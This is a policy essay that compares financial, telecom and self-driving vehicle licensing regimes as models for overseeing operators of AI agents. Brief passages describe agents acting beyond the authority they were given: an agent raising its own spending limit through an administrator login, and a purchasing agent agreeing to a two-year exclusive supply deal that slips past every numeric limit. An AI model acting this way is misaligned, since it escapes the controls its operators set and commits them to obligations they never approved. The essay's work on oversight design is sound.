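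In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The code reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time. From 27 July its staff copied the new software in stages to the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

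At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced more than four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight made up over half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong price.

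When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

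Knight had the warnings, could see its positions, and could have disconnected the router at any moment. No regulator, exchange or outside programmer was nearly as well placed to stop the loss, which is a good reason to put the duty on the operator. But Knight, a licensed operator, did not act in time, and it had given its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic cut-off tied to the $2 million limit would probably have stopped the router long before anyone understood the problem.

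The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year. To assess its compliance, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes, and it fixed only that fault. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this did not certify that its controls complied.

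The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. This was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC 2013). The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was by far the larger punishment. An agent's operator will not always bear the losses its agent causes. If the pump manufacturer's agent sends a supplier hundreds of false orders, much of the cost falls on the supplier, so the penalty and the threat to the licence would have to provide more of the deterrent.

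### Reaching the people who write the software

In the years after Knight's collapse, American regulators also tried to regulate the people who write trading software. Since January 2017, FINRA has required broker-dealers' employees to pass the securities trader exam and register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy. Anyone who supervises that work day to day must also register. The rule covers a lead developer who turns the head trader's idea into a program, but not a junior programmer who writes code to the lead developer's specification.

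FINRA can require these people to register only because they work for its members. If a broker buys a finished algorithm from a software company, FINRA has no authority over that company's programmers. The broker's employee who monitors the algorithm's performance has to register instead. Most brokers will buy the AI models behind their agents, so a similar rule for agents would require someone at the broker to qualify, but no one at the model developer.

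The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, tried to go further with Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Its 2015 proposal would have required more trading firms to register, and would have made firms limit their automatic orders, test their algorithms and keep a repository of their source code. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected the code without a subpoena, as they can ordinary business records.

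Trading firms objected most strongly to giving the government access to their source code. The code is often a firm's most valuable secret, and they feared it might leak from a government computer. Supporters argued that investigators might need it to reconstruct a market disruption, and that firms already had to open other confidential records to inspection. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to see the code. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who became acting chairman two months later, still opposed it because access through the commissioners' approval would deny firms the protections of a subpoena.

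The 2016 version would also have let a trading firm rely on its vendor's certificate that purchased software met the requirements for testing and records, but the firm would have had to make its own checks as well. The CFTC withdrew the proposed regulation in June 2020 and later that year adopted broad principles that require exchanges, rather than software authors, to prevent and manage disruptions from electronic trading.

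A right to inspect code would be less useful for AI agents than for Knight's software. An engineer could have found that the counter had moved by reading Knight's code, but nobody can predict what an agent will do next by reading a model's parameters. Logs of the agent's instructions and actions are more useful to an examiner, and the operator often has them.

### Foreign brokers and their chaperones

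A foreign broker that solicits American investors normally has to register with the SEC. Rule 15a-6, adopted in 1989, sets out the exceptions. A foreign broker may carry out a trade that an American customer requested unprompted, and it may deal with registered American broker-dealers. To seek business from large American institutions, it generally needs a registered American firm, called a chaperone, to act as an intermediary. The rule has no comparable exception for soliciting ordinary retail investors.

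The chaperone takes responsibility for the trades, keeps the records and holds the necessary capital. The foreign broker must agree to give the SEC information on request, and must not let staff with a disqualifying record deal with the Americans. So the SEC has a firm in the United States that it can inspect and punish, even if the people who made the trading decisions are in Singapore.

A similar rule could allow a foreign operator's agent to do business with British suppliers if a licensed British firm took responsibility for the agent and kept its logs. But chaperones work in the securities trade partly because an order can reach an American exchange only through a broker with access to it, whereas an agent can email a supplier directly. The exception for unprompted business would also be hard to apply, because an agent looking for customers might contact Americans on its own initiative,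 and its operator would then have solicited them without deciding to.

### FINRA's position on AI agents

FINRA has not written separate rules for AI agents. It considers its existing rules technology-neutral, and firms remain responsible for compliance when they use generative AI, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. A broker that buys an agent therefore has the same duties as one that builds its own. FINRA's formal proposal of July 2026 concerns how firms review their communications with retail customers, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026).

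The December 2025 report was the first in which FINRA discussed the risks of agents. FINRA warned that an agent may act without anyone's approval or go beyond the authority its user meant to give it. It may also take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result, or harm investors by pursuing a badly designed goal. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it suggested storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used and when.

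Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concluded that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can take action. FINRA was more cautious. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), its chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, described six types of agent that brokers had begun to explore, including ones that write software, look for fraud and execute trades. He warned that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that normal supervision assumes. He also said that his observations created no new legal requirements.

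FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, made firmer suggestions. They include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of FINRA's members now report using generative AI, double the share a year earlier.

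This advice seems to be for agents that brokers run themselves, because customers' agents already have access to trading systems. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a registered broker, began letting customers connect their own agents to a separate account holding only the money they choose to put there. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood discloses that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that the customer bears all the risk. Public, another brokerage, began offering agents in March, and Coinbase and SoFi followed in June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

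The customer is the operator in this arrangement and needs no licence. The broker that finally sends the agent's order to an exchange must still apply the market access limits, regardless of Robinhood's disclosures. But those limits mainly protect brokers and the market, and would not stop an agent from losing everything in the account through a series of bad trades of ordinary size.

Seven House Democrats raised this gap with the SEC in a June letter led by Foster and Sherman (2026). They asked whether a broker's obligations shrink when a customer brings in an outside agent, what liability AI developers bear, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They requested answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that deadline, the SEC had published no reply, according to the personal blog elmerdata.ai, which noted that agencies often answer such letters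 late or privately.

In its November guidance, Britain's FCA takes much the same position as FINRA on bought-in technology. British rules on algorithmic trading, inherited from the European Union, require a firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The firm must also certify each year that the staff who approve a trading algorithm for use, or who monitor it, are fit to do so. This requirement depends on who uses the algorithm, so it applies equally to software the firm bought.

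### What an operator licence could borrow

The pump manufacturer could easily adopt limits that apply before its purchasing agent acts. It could put a simple program between the agent and the suppliers' ordering systems. If the usual order is 400 seals, the program could reject any order above 1,000, any repeat of an order from the same day, and any order that would take the month's total, including undelivered orders, past £20,000. The mistaken order for 4,000 seals would fail the first check, whether the cause was a misread email, a poor model or an attacker.

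The market access rule keeps the limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" so that the customer cannot change them. An operator would likewise have to prevent its agent from changing the limits set for it. An agent with an administrator's login to the purchasing system could raise its own limit while finishing a task.

The manufacturer could also name its head of purchasing as the agent's supervisor and keep a log for inspectors, much as a broker does. But a manufacturer with 40 employees lacks a broker-dealer's compliance department, so all of Rule 3110 would be too burdensome for most operators. The 97 unread emails at Knight are a reason not to count alerts as supervision. It would be better to require fewer alerts, each with a named person who must respond.

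Changes to the model are harder to deal with. Knight planned its own software update and could have had a second technician check it. A company that uses a hosted model may not be able to check an update first, because the developer can change the model on its own servers. FINRA's advice to record the model version helps only if the developer discloses it. A licence could require operators to use a fixed version and retest the agent before moving to a new one, but only the developer can keep the old version available. A duty to do so would have to come from a contract with the developer or a rule that binds developers directly.

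Numeric limits also work best on actions that resemble a securities order, which has a few fields such as price and quantity. Suppose the manufacturer's agent writes to a supplier about a late delivery of bearings and, to get them sooner, agrees to buy from nobody else for two years. It has placed no order and spent nothing, so it passes every limit. A second AI model could check the agent's emails before they go out, but its judgement could be wrong, whereas a spending limit needs only arithmetic. The manufacturer could instead let the agent order only through the suppliers' portals and hold every email for a person to approve. This is close to FINRA's advice to keep agents out of certain systems altogether, but it would lose a good part of the labour savings expected from the agent.

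## Telephone carriers: refusing traffic from unlisted companies

The SEC reaches foreign traders through American brokers, and the FCC uses a similar method against illegal phone calls. Scammers who call Americans pretending to be a bank's fraud department are often abroad and use false names, so the FCC regulates the carriers that pass their calls along. Each American carrier must file an entry in a public database, and carriers may not take calls directly from a company without one. This is registration rather than licensing, because the FCC does little vetting before a company joins. But a carrier that loses its entry can no longer get its calls through to American phones, so the database is probably the clearest working example of counterparty refusal.

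### The path of one call

In July 2024 a financial institution complained to the FCC that strangers were calling its customers. The caller ID showed the bank's fraud-reporting number, which is printed on the back of its debit cards, and some customers believed the callers and lost money. Investigators traced one of the suspect calls to Axfone, a carrier in Czechia, according to the FCC's *Voxbeam Telecommunications Inc* (2026). Axfone gave its customer's name as "Tyler Perry", the name of a famous American film director.

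More calls impersonating banks came through Axfone the following spring. Axfone was the originating carrier, the one that served the caller, and it handed the calls to Voxbeam, a wholesale carrier in Orlando, Florida. Voxbeam was the gateway provider, meaning the first U.S. carrier to receive a call from a foreign carrier and pass it to another U.S. carrier. Other intermediate carriers may then relay the call before it reaches the recipient's carrier.

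Each company in this chain usually knows only the companies directly before and after it. Voxbeam had an account for Axfone but none for the caller, and the recipient's carrier may never have heard of Axfone. So the FCC's main rules make each carrier responsible for the customer or carrier directly before it.

### What a signature asserts

A caller with the right equipment can make caller ID display any number, a practice called spoofing, so caller ID has never been proof of identity. Since June 2021 the FCC has required most carriers to sign the calls on their internet-based networks, using technical standards known as STIR/SHAKEN.

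The originating carrier attaches a short record to the call with the carrier's name, the number shown to the recipient and a grade of A, B or C. It signs the record with a secret key, and the recipient's carrier checks the signature with the matching public key. A carrier needs a digital certificate to sign calls, and an industry body sets the conditions for getting and keeping one.

| Grade | What the signing carrier asserts |
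|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number on display |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with whoever made the call, as is typical for a gateway provider |

A signature identifies the company that vouches for a call but does not show that the call is lawful. A fraudster who rents a number from his carrier can qualify for an A, and a careless carrier can give an A to anybody. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, cites industry data on the ten carriers that generated the most robocalls. Of the calls they originated, 89.4% had an A.

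The signature is still useful to investigators, because it gives them a company to start from. But older telephone equipment cannot carry it, so a call can lose its signature along the way. The May 2026 proposal would make carriers at every point in the path block unsigned calls that arrive over internet-based connections, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

### Checking customers and other carriers

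An originating carrier must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. The FCC has not yet specified which documents to collect, and carriers' checks can be minimal. The FCC proposed a $4.5 million penalty against the carrier Telnyx, its first for failing to know a customer. According to an article on Mondaq, the FCC said a person could open an account with an invented name and address and an email address from a paid service.

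Carriers further along the path must know the upstream provider that hands them calls. The current rule requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that this provider is not sending a "high volume" of illegal traffic, but lets them choose the steps. The FCC now believes that some carriers skip even basic checks because they earn money from every call. Its May proposal would require carriers to collect and verify details of an upstream provider's owners and finances, monitor its traffic, and refuse service to likely sources of illegal calls.

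The FCC considers it more feasible to require thorough checks of carriers than of callers, because there are far fewer carriers. In April 2026 the database listed 10,872 carriers, while the United States had 471 million phone lines and subscriptions at the last count. ZipDX, a telecoms company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that just 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data, and 45 for 90%.

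The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium the FCC has chosen, traces suspicious calls that get through. It asks the recipient's carrier which company delivered the call, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the source. Each carrier has 24 hours to answer.

Carriers file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in 2021. Each filing identifies the business, states whether it signs calls, and describes how it keeps illegal calls off its network. A company officer certifies the filing under penalty of perjury. The carrier must correct the filing within ten business days of any change and recertify it every year by 1 March. Except for emergency calls, other carriers may accept calls directly from a carrier only while its filing appears in the database.

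An American carrier may not accept calls from a foreign carrier outside the database if the calls display American numbers. A foreign carrier that wants to send such calls therefore has a strong reason to join, though the FCC does not require it to.

Axfone had never joined the database. It had been Voxbeam's customer since 2012 but had sent no calls since November 2018, and Voxbeam did not check the database when the account became active again. From 31 March to 2 April 2025, Voxbeam accepted 60,873 calls from Axfone to American numbers. The calls displayed more than 2,800 different caller IDs, many of which belonged to Bank of America, Chase and other large banks. Voxbeam blocked Axfone on 3 April, less than a day after the first traceback request.

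The FCC tried and failed to serve a subpoena on Axfone at a New York address listed on Axfone's website. Voxbeam did answer the FCC's questions. In March 2026 it told the agency that someone had exploited a dormant account, and that it now automatically rejects calls from any source without a valid database number. The next month the FCC proposed a penalty of $4.5 million, or $2,000 for each of the 2,250 calls it had verified. The gateway rule let the FCC seek a penalty from Voxbeam, in Florida, when it could not reach Axfone, in Czechia, and the case changed how Voxbeam behaves. The rule did not stop the calls in time because it depends on the gateway provider checking the list.

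### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters there received 9,581 calls in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging people to write in Biden's name.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. An FCC commissioner said in a published statement that making the recording had required an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which sent the calls using the equipment of Life Corp, a company under the same ownership. Life passed 3,978 of them to Lingo Telecom, a carrier in Michigan, and Lingo put them on the public network with an A-level attestation, according to the FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024).

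Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had applied the grade inadvertently. It later said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The contract was a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had certified that it would identify its customers and that it had a verified link to the numbers it used. Neither Life nor its client had any link to this number. The FCC found that a carrier cannot use a blanket form to pass its duty to a customer. Like the certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed, the form met a requirement on paper, but nobody checked the facts.

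The traceback group identified Lingo by the end of January. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and told all other American carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it did not act within 48 hours. Lingo answered the next day, evidently because it risked losing its whole business, but the primary had taken place two weeks earlier.

In May 2024 the FCC brought separate cases against Kramer, for spoofing, and Lingo, for the false signatures. It proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Lingo settled in August for $1 million. Telecompetitor reported that the settlement allows Lingo to give an A only to calls from numbers it supplied itself, and requires it to confirm each customer's identity from independent records. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September. A New Hampshire jury acquitted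 him of criminal charges in June 2025.

Analysts matched the fake voice to software from ElevenLabs, which reportedly suspended the account that made it. No regulator appears to have acted against the company. The FCC's rules cover callers and carriers, and Kramer could have broken the spoofing rule just as easily with a human impressionist. But ElevenLabs, unlike any carrier, could prevent all its customers from cloning a president's voice. It blocked the voices of some politicians soon afterwards.

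### Removals and results

In December 2024 the FCC warned more than 2,400 carriers that their database filings were deficient, according to TLP's *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). It removed 185 of them from the database on 6 August 2025, and other carriers had two business days to stop taking their calls. On 25 August it removed over 1,200 more, "effectively disconnecting them" from the American phone network (FCC, 2025).

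The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July, reports more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. The two August orders account for 1,388 of them, all carriers whose filings lacked required information. So the mass removals mainly cleaned up the list. Some of these companies may well have carried illegal calls, but the FCC did not have to show that they had. The list has kept growing, from 10,872 filings in April 2026 to over 11,000 in July.

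The FCC removes far fewer carriers for what they do on the network. In June 2026 it removed SK Teleco, which had not properly answered 16 traceback requests. The National Consumer Law Center had complained that other carriers kept accepting SK Teleco's calls while repeated tracebacks identified it as the source. Johnson (2026) reports in *The FCC wants consumers to rate their telecom's anti-robocall protections* that the FCC removed 14 more companies around the start of September.

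In October the FCC banned Mexico IP Phone, which had used deceptive methods (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*). The FCC had earlier accused the company of submitting a falsified authorisation to get phone numbers. On 13 November it cut off eight carriers that had ignored several traceback requests (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Six days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

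It is much harder to tell whether illegal calls have fallen. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, but its totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. More encouragingly, complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, though people may also have become less likely to complain. Both sets of figures predate the mass removals.

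In October 2024, consumer groups wrote in EPIC's *APA Comments* (2024) that people were receiving billions of robocalls a month. Two years later, Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still reported billions of illegal robocalls alone each month. These figures are rough, but they give no sign that removing 1,400 companies caused a large drop.

### False filings and new names

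A list that accepts nearly everyone fills up with poor entries. Carriers have uploaded tax documents and other unrelated papers in place of their plans for stopping robocalls. One filing contained the personal details of somebody who had nothing to do with the company. FCC staff use software to read the plans, and the agency suspects that some carriers deliberately upload files that the software cannot read.

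A false filing carries a base fine of $10,000, but a fine does little to deter a company with no assets. The National Consumer Law Center wants each carrier to post a surety bond or similar guarantee, as money transmitters already must, so that listed carriers are "more than hollow shell companies".

Companies also return after the FCC removes them. A removed carrier needs the consent of two FCC bureaus to file again, but its owners can set up another company. The FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two carriers it had already ordered to stop. The companies had different names but shared staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC also suspects that some people keep "dummy" filings under the names of companies that do not yet carry calls, so that a removed carrier can resume business almost immediately.

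The FCC's usual procedure for removing a carrier takes longer than the three days during which Axfone's calls went through Voxbeam. For a wilful violation, the FCC gives the carrier ten days to respond before removing it. For an ordinary deficiency, it sends a notice and then an order that allows another 14 days.

The July proposals address most of these complaints. FCC staff could hold back a suspicious filing before it appears in the database, and software would check for addresses, emails and owners that match those of removed companies. The ten-day period would fall to five days. The FCC also asked for views on immediate removal in the worst cases, on banning individuals from filing, and on requiring a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. A bank would investigate the company before issuing the letter, and the owners would need a new one each time they changed names.

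These measures would make the register more like a licence. They would also raise costs for small honest carriers, and the FCC has asked whether to exempt companies with three years in business. Even careful vetting at entry would not show what a carrier does afterwards. For example, a Swiss carrier that the FCC named in an August 2026 document about hoax emergency calls was properly registered.

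### Finding a gateway for agents

Suppose an operator abroad runs a purchasing agent that orders goods from British suppliers and doesn't pay for them. A British regulator cannot inspect the operator. Under a version of the gateway rule, the first British company to deal directly with the operator would have to check a register and refuse the business if the operator wasn't listed. The way the agent works would determine which company that is.

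If the agent pays by card or bank transfer, the closest match is the payment firm that first accepts the money in Britain. It already holds a licence and can decline a transaction, but it sees only the payment, not the emails that led to it, and it can't detect an agent that never pays. If the agent orders through an online marketplace, the marketplace is better placed, because it holds the account and sees every order made there. The AI AGENT Act is also based on making platforms refuse unregistered agents. If the operator rented a server in Britain, the cloud host would be the gateway. It could switch the server off in minutes, but it generally doesn't know what its customers' software is doing, and the operator could rent another abroad the same day.

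The vendor of the pump manufacturer's agent could similarly sign each order to assert that it knows the manufacturer and has confirmed that the agent may use the manufacturer's account. The mistaken order for 4,000 seals would then arrive with a valid A. The signature would help the supplier know whom to ring, but not whether the order was right. The vendor would have to do the checking itself, because relying on a tick-box form from the customer would repeat Lingo's mistake.

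Removal would be a severe penalty if one vendor served thousands of firms. When the FCC removes a carrier from its list, the carrier's honest customers lose their service too. In July the FCC proposed that these customers should at least receive notice. If a regulator removed the agent's vendor on two days' notice, the manufacturer might have to go back to ordering its seals by hand.

The FCC's rules may soon apply to some companies that sell calling agents. Its July proposals would clarify that the duty to file extends in certain cases to dialling platforms, cloud services and call centres, as the law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). An agent's ability to make sales calls could then depend on whether its vendor is listed in the database.

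Most of what agents do does not use the phone network, and internet traffic has far fewer places where a gateway rule could apply. A call to an American phone has to end at a carrier, displays a number from a single national plan, and passes between companies that have contracts with each other. This lets some 11,000 companies police 471 million lines. An email or web request can go from a server in any country straight to a supplier's system. The networks in between usually have no contract with the sender and cannot read the contents, which are normally encrypted. The message also does not have to disclose whether a person or an agent sent it. The first company able to refuse it may be the supplier, which could be a firm of 40 people with no way of checking.

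Email is a partial exception, because a few companies run a large share of the world's mailboxes. Since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to prove which domain the messages come from. Like a STIR/SHAKEN signature, this proof identifies the sender but doesn't show that the message is honest. An agent that writes individually to thirty suppliers would also fall far below the threshold.

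## Self-driving vehicles in Britain: one law for developer and operator

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* regulates both the developers and the operators of self-driving vehicles. One company is responsible for how a vehicle drives. If the vehicle travels with nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator is also responsible for the journey. The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers in a loosely similar way. By contrast, money transmitters, brokers and telephone carriers all need permission to operate, but the companies that write their software mostly do not.

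Britain's division between developer and operator comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland respectively. Parliament adopted the report's outline and left most of the detail to regulations.

### Two kinds of permission

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a single vehicle or a whole type of vehicle if it passes a self-driving test. To pass, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" while its own equipment controls it, without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. The government must publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

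The authorisation lists the vehicle's self-driving features and the places and circumstances in which each may operate. A feature for motorways might need a "user-in-charge", a person on board who is not driving but can take over when the vehicle signals them to. A driverless taxi would have a "no-user-in-charge" feature, which works without one.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", named in a public register. This can be the carmaker, the company that wrote the software or a joint venture between them, so the law need not specify in advance which of them counts as the developer. A journey without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator.

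| | Authorised self-driving entity | Licensed no-user-in-charge operator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Good repute, good financial standing, competence to carry out its duties | Good repute, good financial standing, competence to carry out its duties |
| Continuing duty | Ensure that the vehicle still passes the self-driving test | Detect problems during a journey and respond to them |
| Grounds for a sanction | Breach of a requirement, or a traffic infraction by the vehicle | Breach of a requirement |
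| Sanctions | Compliance, redress and penalty notices; restriction, suspension or withdrawal of the vehicle's authorisation | Compliance, redress and penalty notices; suspension or withdrawal of the licence |

A compliance notice orders a company to prevent a repeat of the problem. A redress notice orders it to make amends to road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". The government will set the maximum fine by regulation and can tie it to the company's turnover.

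The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold information it has to provide. An individual convicted of this offence faces up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information would have warned of. Senior managers who consented to the offence are guilty too. Anyone who uses a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it faces up to two years in prison, unless the vehicle has an authorised feature and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

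The Law Commissions wanted each operator to submit a safety case, a documented argument that its service is safe. It would cover the operator's data connections, staff training, rest breaks and plans for incidents. The operator would also have to keep its control centre in Great Britain, so that the regulator could inspect it. The first licences would last five years, whereas a vehicle's authorisation would have no expiry date because buyers need to rely on it. Parliament left all these points to the regulations.

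### Why the Law Commissions separated the roles

A driverless vehicle will sometimes encounter a situation it cannot handle. In one example in the Law Commissions' report, a vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle still has to determine whether the path is safe. A vehicle that relied entirely on staff to watch the road and intervene in emergencies would be driven remotely, which the scheme does not cover.

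The operator's staff also talk to passengers and the police, and clear stranded vehicles. Depending on the licence, the operator may have to maintain the vehicles and install updates. But only the developer can correct the driving software. The British motor industry's trade body told the Commissions that the developer is also best placed to judge which updates are critical to safety. The developer specifies how to oversee and maintain the vehicle safely, and the operator must show how it will meet that specification.

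The work does not necessarily need two companies, and the British Commissions expected the first developers to operate their own fleets. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, had proposed giving all the duties to a single "Automated Driving Provider", which would have no other company to blame. The British Commissions rejected this because it would give a few large developers a monopoly of automated passenger and freight services. They divided the roles mainly to protect competition, rather than because manufacturers could not run a control centre.

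The Commissions also chose to license organisations instead of individual staff, whereas Germany requires the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle to be a qualified engineer or technician. They thought safety might depend less on individual skill than on good connections, suitable screens and enough people. An operator needs enough staff to cope when a flood or a protest halts many vehicles at once. They recommended no new offence for remote assistants, because an employer could use it to shift blame onto overworked staff. The same concern applies to the individual test in *The AI Driver's Licence*.

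### A faulty update and ignored alerts

Suppose a developer sends new software overnight to 200 driverless taxis that another company operates. The update makes them misread one design of "no entry" sign. By morning, taxis are entering one-way streets the wrong way and stopping when they meet oncoming traffic. Each sends an alert to the operator's control centre, where staff, used to false alarms, dismiss the alerts for three hours.

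The developer has failed to keep the vehicles able to drive safely and legally. Each wrong turn is also a traffic infraction, which the Act defines as something that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The government can therefore issue notices to the developer without showing that it tested the update carelessly. The developer is exempt only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's breach of the licensing rules. The update caused the misreading, so this exception would not apply, even to the taxis that staff could have stopped in the third hour. It might apply if the developer had sent out a correction and the operator had breached its licence by not installing it.

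The operator is not responsible for the misreading, but it has failed to detect and respond to problems, much as Knight Capital did. If the regulations turn the Act's general objective into a specific duty, the operator could face a fine and have to compensate people for the harm its inaction caused. A badly installed update would be harder to judge. Some people the Law Commissions consulted warned that it might be impossible to tell whether the software or the installation was at fault.

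Before the update, the developer should tell the operator what is changing and whether the vehicles have any new limitations. Once the alerts begin, the operator should send the developer the time, place and software version of each alert. The developer then needs to warn every other operator of the same vehicle, since some may not have noticed the fault. Both companies should also inform the regulator.

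The Act allows regulations to require this exchange, including between private companies, but does not itself require it. The offence of withholding safety information covers only information that a company owes to the government. An operator that failed to pass its alerts to the developer would probably face a notice instead of a prosecution.

If the government suspected that the taxis no longer passed the test, it could suspend their authorisation while it investigated. Suspending a type authorisation would stop every fleet from using those vehicles without a driver, including fleets whose operators had responded well. The government could instead vary the authorisation temporarily, for example to exclude streets with the troublesome sign.

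### What is in force in December 2026

The provisions on authorisation, operator licences and sanctions are not yet in force. The government expects to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and the consultation on ten draft principles closed only on 9 September 2026. The government had also promised to consult on the draft rules in the second half of the year, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*.

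A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services opened on 15 May 2026 and allows trials without a safety driver. The government grants the permits, but a London service also needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process.

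Uber and the British company Wayve used the older rules for private hire cars instead. They began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, with a licensed driver in each car who stays legally responsible throughout the journey. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, 2026). The drivers were still on board at the start of November (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026).

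Britain therefore has no results from the two-company design. The pilots do not test it, because a human driver still does the operator's job. *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), an October report by the London Assembly Transport Committee, gives some idea of the problems ahead. The committee heard of vehicles that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and of disjointed dealings with the emergency services. It heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger during an assault or medical emergency. Better driving software would help with the hesitation and unexpected manoeuvres, but the other problems are largely for an operator to solve.

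### Type, plate and territory

A type authorisation works because the government can describe the vehicle closely enough for one assessment to apply to every copy. Two companies may buy the same AI purchasing agent but give it different instructions, tools and logins, so a regulator would learn fairly little about one company's agent by testing the other's. A regulator could still approve a narrow product, such as an agent that only reorders stock through a fixed set of supplier portals.

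A vehicle also has a number plate and a physical location. Once the relevant powers are in force, the police will be able to seize a driverless vehicle to find out who its owner, self-driving entity and operator are. A supplier who receives an odd email from an AI agent has no comparable way to identify who is responsible for it.

The closest match is the vehicle's defined operating area. An operator can restrict an agent to approved suppliers and a monthly budget, much as an authorisation might restrict a taxi to certain streets. But the government sets the taxi's limits after assessing the vehicle, while the pump manufacturer chooses its own agent's limits and can change them in a minute. If the agent can browse the web and send email, its operating area has no obvious limit.

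Traffic law also has an existing test of bad driving. The Act compares a vehicle with a human driver, on the assumption that nothing can be proved about the driver's state of mind. This avoids the problem of intent that arises in securities law, but only because offences such as speeding do not depend on intent. The same definition would not cover an agent that deceived a supplier, so a rule for agents would need its own list of prohibited results.

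Some agents have no company willing to act as their self-driving entity. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, the agent provider might have to take on the role, or the operator if it built the agent itself.

### Does responsibility move to the maker as autonomy rises?

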